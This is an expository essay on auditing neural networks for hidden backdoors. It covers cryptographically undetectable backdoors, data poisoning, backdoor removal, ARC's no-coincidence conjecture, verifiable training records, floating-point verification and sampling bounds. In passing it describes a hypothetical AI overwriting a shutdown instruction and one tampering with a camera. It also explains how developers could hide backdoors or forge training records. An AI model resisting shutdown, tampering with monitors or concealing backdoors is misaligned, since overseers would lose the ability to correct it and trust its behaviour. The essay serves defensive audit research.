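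The worst-case theorems don't rule out a correct verifier for a single model, because for any fixed network and property, a one-line program prints the right answer. This exception disappears if the limit holds for all verifiers, fast or slow. In that case, honest and altered training runs can be paired so that both runs produce exactly the same file 99% of the time. When the files match, a program that reads only the file must give the same verdict on both, although only one developer has a secret. Evidence about which developer produced the file has to come from elsewhere, such as training records.

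Two identical files also give identical outputs, so the difference lies in what the developers know. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, even unaltered models contain collisions that outsiders can't find, but the maker of an altered model can produce one for any input. The property "no two inputs collide" is therefore false for both kinds of model, and a verifier is correct to reject both. But the auditor wants to know whether anybody holds a secret, which isn't a property of the model's outputs.

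The 2022 kind of undetectability is different because it allows honest and altered files to differ in ways that only a very slow algorithm could find. A property could then hold for honest models and fail for altered ones, and no efficient verifier could tell the two apart. The one-line loophole would still exist, but the auditor could not use it.

Judging a large batch of models can be easier than judging one. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can detect a faint statistical trace of tampering, though its advantage is at most about e. If a developer altered every model independently, an auditor could run the test on each and compare the share of positive results with the share expected from honest models. This comparison isn't possible with one model, but with an advantage of 0.01, tens of thousands of models would be enough for a fairly confident verdict on the developer.

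### Which models the results cover

The July 2026 result covers only feedforward networks with a random, untrained first layer and later layers that roughly preserve distances. The first layer must also have fewer outputs than inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary ReLU networks generally fail the condition on distances, because a ReLU turns every negative number into 0 and so can merge points that were far apart. Leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative number through, is acceptable. The result doesn't cover the transformers behind language models.

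e also depends on the network's first layer. If that layer has n inputs and m outputs, e is about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A layer that reduces 1,000 bits to 100 numbers gives an e of about 0.32, so the limit would allow a verifier to reject every altered model and still accept nearly a third of the honest ones. For e to be 0.01, the layer needs 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs. With a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it would have to reduce 150,528 numbers to about 15 in a single random step, which would discard most of what a classifier needs.

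Both 2022 results for auditors who have the weights concern networks with one hidden layer. Later work extended them to some language models, but as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, the methods are far from practical, and even models whose makers hid nothing must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. An auditor could refuse any model that contains such circuits, since ordinary training doesn't need them.

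A backdoor is also of little use unless it lets its owner do something other people can't. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by comparing the closest collision an efficient outsider can find with the collisions the maker can produce. If the outsider's outputs are 100 times as far apart as the maker's, the backdoor has a strength of 100. If the strength is below 1, the outsider does better than the maker.

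Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out that one of the 2022 backdoors has a strength below 1. It was meant to let its owner change a model's answer with a small change to the input, but someone without the secret can efficiently find changes that work even better. This is less surprising given that one gradient step usually flips the output of a random network. The backdoor may still be undetectable, but an auditor checking robustness can reject the model by finding a counterexample, without detecting the backdoor. Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the technical issues with the 2022 paper, some of which Neekon Vafa also raised, need further work. The July 2026 paper, which Vafa co-wrote, proves that the strength of its backdoors grows exponentially with n/m.

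### Backdoors made with poisoned data

Most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models enter through poisoned training data. The attacker picks a secret rule, such as a certain writing style, and adds examples that pair inputs fitting the rule with the response the attacker wants. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) argues that no attacker can protect such a rule the way cryptography protects a signature.

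If training on labelled examples teaches a model the secret rule, then that training procedure is an algorithm for learning the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn. If the attacker's model misses 5% of the triggers and reacts wrongly to 2% of other inputs, the defender's model should have about the same error rates.

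Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using two rules of the same form, each depending on a secret key. When the key was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. When learning the key amounted to a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance level.

This is reassuring about outsiders who can only slip examples into a developer's training data, but less so about developers. Kaneko excludes backdoors that enter through the weights themselves or through the random numbers used in training, as the 2022 paper's backdoors do. The defender also needs a representative set of labelled triggers. Investigators may have one after an attack, but an auditor checking a model before release probably doesn't. And reconstructing a rule from its triggers is a different task from noticing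 that a model has a secret rule.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Aaronson gives the example of a benign backdoor, a secret instruction that shuts down a dangerous AI. The AI might be unable to find the instruction in its own weights, but it could surround itself with code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command. Auditors and customers can use the same idea against a dishonest developer. Goldwasser and colleagues use Zamir's comparison of this approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

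The method goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To find 3 + 5, we pick a random number, say 40, and ask the program for 3 + 40 and 5 − 40. The first answer is 43. The second is −35, which becomes 65 when we add 100 to bring it back into the range 0 to 99. We then ask for 43 + 65, which is 108, and the program keeps the last two digits, giving 8. Tampering with the program's answer to 3 + 5 would not affect this result, because we don't ask that question. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If we repeat the process 101 times with fresh random numbers and take the majority answer, the chance of error falls to about 1%.

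For a machine-learning model, the guarantee is that the cleaned answers are essentially those of a model the defender could have chosen without seeing the suspect one. A cleaned answer about a particular tax return may still be wrong, but not because the developer wanted it to be. The defender doesn't need access to the weights or have to assume that the developer is honest. But the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can confirm with a modest random sample.

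The guarantee also requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern. Nature determines these answers, so the attacker can't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the guarantee for several kinds of simple pattern.

| Correct answers are close to | Defender obtains | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|
| a yes-or-no function made of a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree | a whole clean model | stays of the same order |
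| a linear function of n inputs | one clean answer at a time | grows about n-fold |
| a linear function plus harmless random noise | one clean answer at a time | grows about n⁰·⁹-fold |
| a polynomial of degree d in n inputs | one clean answer at a time | grows about (nd²)ᵈ-fold |

The linear case shows where the loss of accuracy comes from. To get a clean answer at a chosen input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, runs the suspect model on both, and extends the line through the answers. Each input on its own looks like a typical random input, so the attacker can't have corrupted many of them. The defender repeats this and takes the median. But with many input variables, the two points tend to be far from the chosen input and close to each other. If they are 99 and 100 steps away and each answer is off by up to 0.01, the extended line can be off by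 1.99. With 100 input variables, the basic theorem guarantees clean answers within 1 of the truth only if the suspect model is within 0.0005 of the truth on most inputs.

The defender needs no correctly labelled examples, whereas learning the linear function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n. The number of queries to the suspect model doesn't grow with n either. For polynomials, the error can quickly become too large for the method to be useful. With 100 inputs and degree 2, it could grow by a factor of around 160,000, ignoring constants.

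Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. Nobody has shown that a language model's correct answers are close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Where the method applies, its guarantee covers the suspect model and the surrounding procedure together, as with the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed. The original file remains uncertified, and anyone who runs it without the procedure is exposed to the backdoor again.

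### The assumptions after December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the affected systems. According to the companies, the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His advice doesn't confirm that either is affected. If the weaknesses show that factoring is easier than people thought, a network built around the product of two large primes would no longer be a good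 example of one that is hard to judge.

The July 2026 result assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the main post-quantum standards also depend on lattices. It doesn't use factoring or elliptic curves, so the December announcement gives no reason to doubt it, although outsiders can't check this until the companies publish the details.

Anthropic's separate findings about lattices, from November 2026, come closer. They include a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, puts the running time for the simplest cases at about n to a power proportional to log n. For very large n, this is far faster than experts had expected. At the sizes in use, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰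 quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the speed-up appears only when a number called the degree is extremely large, whereas the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024.

Bogdanov and colleagues trace their assumption to learning with errors, which is roughly the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. In its plain form, this problem involves unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on those, with or without a quantum computer, and CIRG considers some of Anthropic's other findings evidence in their favour. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has also led to slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers, but again on structured lattices. The assumption behind the July 2026 result is therefore no less credible than before, and perhaps slightly more.

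The 2022 paper relies partly on a continuous version of learning with errors and partly on the planted clique problem, which is to find a large group of mutual friends hidden in an otherwise random network. Planted clique isn't a lattice problem, and neither the companies' statement nor CIRG's assessment mentions it.

A future break of the cryptographic assumptions would affect the two papers' results differently. The alterations in the 2022 paper are hidden only from algorithms that can't solve the underlying problems, so a break could allow an auditor to detect them. In the July 2026 paper, honest and altered models are statistically close, so an auditor couldn't tell them apart with any amount of computation. That paper uses the lattice assumption only to prove that outsiders can't find collisions. If somebody broke that assumption, an auditor could perhaps find collisions in both kinds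 of model, and the developer's secret would lose much of its value.

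## Whether records of training can supply the missing proof

An auditor who receives a file of weights sees only the result of training. The developer could have recorded the whole process, and that record may contain information that no efficient algorithm can recover from the weights. Similarly, anyone who watches a computer multiply two large primes knows the factors, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product alone.

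ARC wants to use records of training to explain trained models well enough to predict rare failures. Its plan assumes that surprising behaviour in a network always has a structural reason, which somebody could write down and give to a verifier as advice.

### From coincidences to circuits

The assumption comes from mathematics. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any other proportion. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, they would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

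Eric Neyman published a precise version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates never send two different inputs to the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that reads 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

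- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept, and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice concerns a single circuit, as a certificate does, but V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that C shuffles all strings of 3n bits at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. If these events are roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − 1/N) to the power N², where N = 2ⁿ. Since (1 − 1/N) to the power N is about 1/e, the result is about e^(−N), or

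chance of P ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, a typical circuit sends about a million of these inputs to outputs ending in 20 zeros, and the chance that it sends none is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. Neyman's recipe for random circuits can produce fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ different circuits of this size, so if chance were the only explanation, we wouldn't expect any of them to have the property.

Some circuits do have property P, however. The circuit that flips every bit obviously has it, because it turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has it for a reason that fits into a reasonably short string, even if no person could follow that reason.

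ARC first tried ordinary circuits with one output bit and the property "always outputs 1". This didn't work, because deep random circuits often compute a constant. A verifier could also succeed without advice by running the circuit on a few inputs.

### The difference between 99% and 100%

Suppose V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, whatever the advice. V would then be a sound and complete checker of short certificates for P, and NP would equal coNP. To prove this, take any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves everything unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote has this the wrong way round.)

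Deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-complete, so short certificates for P would give short certificates for every problem in coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, P has such certificates. ARC's researchers, like most theorists, believe that NP and coNP differ.

*A computational no-coincidence principle* explains that allowing V to be wrong about 1% of random circuits makes its task much easier. V could begin by counting the types of gate and accept any circuit with unusual proportions. It would wrongly accept many of these circuits, but few random circuits have unusual proportions, so the errors would stay within the 1%.

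Some errors seem unavoidable. A circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does, which means the circuit has P, is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has P. If the only advice available is that the first n bits don't change, V also accepts the 63% that lack P.

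V is therefore complete but not sound, and an auditor needs soundness most. The 99% also refers to random circuits. A trained network isn't a typical random network, so it could easily be among the cases V is allowed to get wrong. If V accepted a model, the auditor would learn that the model has some structure that might make the property true, which might justify further investigation but wouldn't prove that the property holds.

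### Evidence and doubts

ARC randomly sampled small reversible circuits with property P and found that each had an obvious structure that explained why it had P. Small circuits have little room for complicated reasons, so this is weak evidence about large ones. Neyman says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

One objection is that most mathematical truths have no short explanation. For example, a simple program may run for exactly 100 steps for no particular reason. ARC replies that this isn't an outrageous coincidence. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no particular reason. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to occur even once among all the possibilities, and ARC chose P to meet that condition.

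Aaronson is sceptical for a different reason. He suspects that when a network does have such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". He still likes the question because it has an answer, and that answer would reveal something about how much anyone can learn from a network's weights.

The conjecture may not be settled for a long time. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, provided that the property P is as rare as it seems. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that the complexity classes P and NP differ. Presenting a family of circuits with a proof that they all have property P would not refute the conjecture, because V could use that proof as advice. A refutation would have to show that counterexamples exist without identifying them. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from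 the usual axioms of mathematics. As of November 2026, the Alignment Research Center's blog had announced neither a proof nor a refutation.

A reader of Neyman's post found a way to strengthen the conjecture, using an extra assumption. Suppose V wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits that lack P. Recognizing these errors is a problem in NP, because each has a short proof consisting of the advice that led V to accept the circuit and an input that violates P. Since finding a violation of P is NP-complete, an efficient algorithm can translate any circuit C into a circuit C′ that lacks P exactly when C is one of V's errors. A stricter verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and C′. It still accepts every circuit with P, because their translations also have P. If C is an error, C′ lacks P, so V may reject C′, in which case the stricter verifier rejects C.

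We also assume that V takes this chance at least some fixed fraction of the time. Repeating the procedure then makes the error rate as small as we like, but the computation required may rise very steeply because each translation can enlarge the circuit. The error rate never reaches zero, so this doesn't prove that NP = coNP.

### The conjecture for neural networks

Random reversible circuits don't look much like neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out which random networks could replace them. The estimate e^(−2ⁿ) holds only if different inputs give nearly independent outputs. Whether they do depends on the activation function, the operation each unit applies to its weighted sum.

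Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 become more correlated as they pass through a very wide random ReLU network whose weights are scaled so that the signals neither grow nor shrink. The correlation is 0.61 after one layer, 0.68 after two and 0.74 after three. It continues towards 1, so a deep network of this kind treats almost all inputs alike. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from every ReLU's output changes these correlations to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and they continue towards zero.

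Subtracting this constant makes the ReLU's average output zero when its input is a standard normal variable. Dunbar and Aaronson prove, using an approximation for wide networks, that correlations die out exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average is zero. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU and GELU need a shift. The remaining dependence between outputs is small, but not as small as researchers have proved for reversible circuits. Matching the result for reversible circuits might take networks of exponential width.

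Their version of the conjecture replaces P with the property that no input makes all of a tanh network's outputs negative. As printed, it gives the network n inputs, each −1 or 1, and n outputs. If the outputs are independent, each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making them all negative, so about 37% of random networks have the property by luck, and no verifier could accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. The version in Aaronson's talk avoids this problem by using 2n input bits, which restores the estimate e^(−2ⁿ).

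Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They write that if it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That conclusion is too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property. A very rare kind of inscrutable circuit would refute it, and training might never produce one.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

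Even if every model has a short explanation, that explanation may be hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. If so, programs can be scrambled so that, when two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a scrambled version came from. A programmer could then write a program whose good behaviour has an obvious reason, scramble it, and leave no practical way to recover that reason from the code.

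Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, concluded in 2026 that analysing finished weights is hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes recording each piece of structure as training adds it, before later steps can obscure it. Winer points out that ordinary training, though it isn't designed to scramble the weights, optimises them to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us.

ARC has stated this idea as a version of its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that analysing weights can estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling. A training algorithm turns a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data, into a trained model. An explaining algorithm takes the same seed and produces advice about that model in roughly the time training takes. With this advice, an estimator should match sampling on average over seeds and over questions about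 the model. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

### From monitoring to an estimate

Winer describes the whole plan as a pipeline with four stages.

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for an estimator that works from the weights.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
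4. Train the model to make that estimate smaller.

In a simple example from ARC, a failure happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ random trials, on average, to observe one failure. If the advice establishes that the conditions are independent, about three million trials are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸.

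The estimate depends heavily on that advice. If some rare phrase triggers all three conditions together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC expects a complete explanation to mention the phrase, but the estimator, unlike a proof checker, has no rule for rejecting an incomplete explanation.

ARC also doesn't know what form the advice should take. Winer considers AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are a short description of the finished network, but reconstructing the network from it means repeating the training. A longer program might reproduce the network faster. Winer guesses that useful advice could be a series of such programs, from short and slow to long and fast.

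He admits that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and says that continued failure would be a huge red flag. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC says it can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks. Explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. One of those networks has 432 weights, and frontier models have about two billion times as many.

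In the post *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to ARC as executive director in 2026, assesses the plan's two assumptions separately. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The plan also requires that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself, which he considers less than 50% likely. Overall, he puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

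One conceptual difficulty is deciding which facts an explanation may assume. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the network has to assume that regularity. But it can't assume that "the model behaves well when asked to", since the explanation is supposed to test that. ARC now intends to assume only facts about the data and to explain everything the network computes from them. Winer defends this division by arguing that nobody has optimised nature to deceive us, though he makes an exception for poisoned data.

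That division becomes harder to maintain when a model uses search engines or hires people, because its success then depends on things outside its weights. We usually explain what people do by their goals. For example, shops have food because competent staff want to stock the shelves. If an AI guards a diamond, we could similarly say that the security camera shows a diamond because a competent AI wants it to. But this explanation works equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera.

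### Whether a short digest would do

A full record of training would be enormous. Saving a two-terabyte model after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Neyman has asked whether a short digest could replace the full record.

Aaronson models training as an efficiently computable function f that turns a record x, containing the data and the random numbers, into a model f(x) of n bits. The record is much longer than the model, perhaps n² bits, and some facts about the model may be easy to compute from x but not from the model alone. He asks whether there is always a digest of length proportional to n that is easy to compute from x and makes all the same facts easy to compute.

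Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N = 33, which is 3 × 11, and let the "model" be the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by N. If x is 1,234, the model is 16. An auditor might ask for the remainder when 5ˣ is divided by N, which is 31. The model determines this answer because the remainders of the powers of 2 and of 5 both repeat every ten steps. With large numbers, anyone who has x can calculate the answer quickly by repeated squaring, but nobody knows an efficient way to calculate it from the model alone.

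In this example a good digest exists. Dividing x by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 leaves 14, and 14 gives the same answers as 1,234 for every base that shares no factor with 33. When N is the product of two large primes p and q, the digest is the remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). But anyone who knows that divisor and N can easily work out p and q, so computing the digest this way requires the factors of N. Nobody has proved that every other digest fails too. (Aaronson calls the model's base a generator of the whole group of numbers that share no factor with N. No such generator exists for two different odd primes, but a base whose powers take as long as possible to repeat works.)

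The digest in the example has to let an auditor answer questions that nobody has asked yet. If the auditor instead fixes a short list of questions in advance, the developer can compute the answers during training and save them. The auditor then has to trust those answers or find a way to check them.

### Records supplied by the developer

How much an auditor has to trust a training record depends on how the record is used. If it only helps somebody find a certificate, a false record can waste time but can't lead to a wrong verdict, because a sound checker rejects a faulty certificate. An estimator of the kind ARC wants lacks this protection. A developer who planted the phrase that triggers all three conditions could leave it out of the record, and the estimate would stay at 10⁻¹⁸.

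The auditor could check the record by running the training again with the same code, data and random numbers, and comparing the weights. This takes as much computation as the original training. The results may also differ slightly, because computers round after each addition and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance.

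Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and the auditor repeats only some of the stretches of training in between. Other researchers soon showed how to forge such records with less computation than training takes. Random spot checks are also poor at catching a single change. If an auditor repeated 300 of 10,000 stretches, the chance of exposing the fraud would be 95% if the developer had falsified 100 of them, but 3% if the developer had falsified only one.

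Cryptographic proofs of training can cover every step without the auditor having to repeat any of them, and they can keep the data secret. A system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024 did this for an image classifier with about ten million weights, but took around 15 minutes to prove each training step.

Even a perfect replay of training would miss the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe. The developer samples the network's first layer in a way that hides collisions in it, and can do the rest of the training honestly. Repeating the training from that first layer reproduces the file exactly, but the developer still knows how to find the collisions.

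To prevent this, the auditor can stop the developer from choosing the random numbers. For example, the developer picks a random string and publishes its hash. The auditor then publishes another string, and the developer reveals the original one. Combining the two strings bit by bit gives a seed that neither side controls. If everyone can check that the first layer came from this seed, the developer knows no more about the layer's collisions than anyone else.

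The developer must also commit to the code and data before seeing the seed, and must report every run. This matters for ARC's proposed guarantee because it holds only on average over seeds. Suppose the estimates are badly wrong for 1% of seeds. A single public draw has a 1% chance of picking one of them, but a developer who can secretly discard runs has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 100 draws, and may be able to recognise it.

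A developer can poison the training data even if the seed is public. But if the auditor has the real data, it includes the poisoned examples, though they aren't marked. The auditor then has some of the material needed to reconstruct a secret rule with Kaneko's method.

A proof of training also can't show whether an honestly reported run produced a good model. All ten faulty addition transformers could have had flawless training records.

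## What an audit of one model can claim

Users interact with a model through a program that loads its weights, does arithmetic at some level of precision and may call other software. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore distinguishes the theoretical network, a function of real numbers, from the deployed network, which is that function as a particular environment computes it. An audit of "one model" has a definite meaning only if the auditor specifies everything that could change the verdict.

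| What to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weights | Rounding them to fewer digits to speed up the model produces a different network |
| Numerical precision | 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic |
| Inference code and hardware | They determine the order of additions, which affects rounding |
| Instructions, filters and tools | A search engine can feed the model text that no tester wrote |
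| Property | "Gives no useful help to a poisoner" depends on who judges the answers |
| Input region or distribution | A result for English questions doesn't cover other languages |

Most of these are easy to record. For example, the auditor can publish a hash of the weights and the code, so anyone with the files can check that they are the audited ones. The order of additions is harder to record because it can depend on how many requests a server handles at once. The same prompt may then produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. *No Soundness in the Real World* treats the output for each input as the set of all results the environment could produce, and requires the property to hold for all of them.

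Customers of an online service can't see which network it runs. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol for checking this without requiring identical digits. It accepts a result if each operation is within a stated tolerance, and it narrows any dispute to a single operation that takes little computation to repeat.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use, computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. For positive x, this follows from rewriting the formula as 1 − 1/(x + 1). But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows that the usual 32-bit program doesn't have this property. The input 15 gives 0.9375, while the larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994.

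The addition causes the problem. The exact sum is 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds the sum to 16.00000381. The denominator has grown by more than the numerator, and the fraction falls. The proof is correct, but the deployed program computes a different function because it rounds.

One remedy is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs containing networks or parts of networks, the largest with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools returned the right verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

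*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) takes a different approach, based on a number L that limits how fast one label's lead over another can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is 3, L is 8 and the input moves by at most 0.3, the lead shrinks by at most 2.4 and the label stays the same. Murray examined an existing certifier that makes this check and assumes the network computes exactly. For ordinary trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances researchers normally use for these networks, from 0.14 to 0.3, a search starting from the test images found none.

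Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and the certifier still approved most images, but at least 0.25% to 7.9% of its certificates at the normal distances were now false, depending on the network. Rounding therefore matters much more if the developer may be dishonest. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that a verifier that ignores rounding guarantees nothing against malicious inputs or weights.

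Murray's own certifier also allows for the largest rounding error that any input in the region could cause. In 32-bit arithmetic, this allowance reduced the share of test images both correctly classified and certified from 95.4% to 95.3% for handwritten digits, and from 36.0% to 27.5% for CIFAR-10 photographs. In 16-bit arithmetic, it certified nothing. That is discouraging for large models because some neural network chips favour 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

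In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes a proof's conclusions completely irrelevant. Murray's results suggest that this claim is too strong for small classifiers from honest developers. But Hatfield-Dodds was talking about models with billions of weights, which Murray's experiments don't cover.

Fixing the order of additions would help. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that propagating ranges gives correct limits for a deployed program if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. This guarantee doesn't hold if the order can vary, and the paper conjectures that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Running the network in whole numbers is another option, because their sum is the same in any order as long as the total isn't too large to store.

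### Three conclusions

An audit that finds nothing wrong with a model's behaviour can support one of three conclusions.

| Conclusion | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for every input in a region | "No change of up to 1/255 per colour value alters this photograph's label" | A certificate and a sound checker |
| Estimated for a distribution | "With 95% confidence, at most 3 in 10,000 requests like last month's get a harmful answer" | A random sample and a reliable judge |
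| No failure found | "Ten specialists tried for two weeks to get a recipe for poison, and failed" | A record of what they tried |

A proof covers rare and malicious inputs as well as common ones, but only inside the region. An estimate can cover everything that users typically send, but it allows some failures and can't tell anyone which inputs cause them. (An estimate that ARC's methods compute from the weights also belongs in the middle row. For a single model, though, it doesn't come with a confidence limit like the one in the example.)

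People easily mistake a failure to find counterexamples for proof that a property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that a program is complete but not sound if it searches the deployed network for counterexamples and returns "holds" when it finds none.

The more likely a search was to find a fault if there was one, the stronger the evidence when it finds nothing. An auditor can measure this likelihood by having the same specialists search other models whose faults the auditor already knows. If they find nine out of ten of those faults, their failure to find one in the audited model is fairly good evidence that it has no fault of that kind.

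### Three billion trials

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs in some distribution. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So if n trials produce no failure, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n.

The 95% confidence level describes the audit method. If the model's true failure rate is above a given limit, an auditor who runs enough trials to support that limit has at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

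Ten thousand trials without a failure put an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, this allows up to 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. At one second each, these would take 95 years on a single copy of the model, or about five weeks on a thousand copies.

Twenty thousand random trials without a failure give an upper limit of 150 failures per million inputs. The ten faulty addition transformers that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found typically failed on fewer than two inputs per million, far below that limit.

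The formula requires the trials to be independent. If an auditor rewords each of a thousand questions a thousand times, and all the rewordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the million answers provide about as much information as a thousand independent trials. If the person or program grading the answers notices only a share d of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(dn), so a grader who misses half of them doubles it.

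### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The sampling bound applies to inputs drawn from the auditor's distribution, but an adversary can choose inputs deliberately. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular string of eight letters. Ordinary users almost never type that string, so the auditor's bound is correct, but someone who knows the string can make the model fail every time. There are about 209 billion such strings, so even if the auditor spent all three billion trials on random ones, the chance of hitting the right one would be 1.4%.

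This can happen without anyone planting a weakness. For the linear unit w·x from the discussion of random networks, one small step along w often flips the sign of the output for a colour photograph. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the output only 1/388 as much. An auditor could therefore try billions of random changes of that size to a typical photograph without flipping the label.

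Auditors can and should search for bad inputs the way an adversary would. But a search has no known probability of reaching each bad input, so the 3/n formula doesn't apply to it. If the search finds nothing, auditors can report only that they found no failure. Only a proof that covers every input in the region can rule out failures on inputs an adversary chooses, and only if the adversary has to stay inside that region.

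### When a developer tests many candidates

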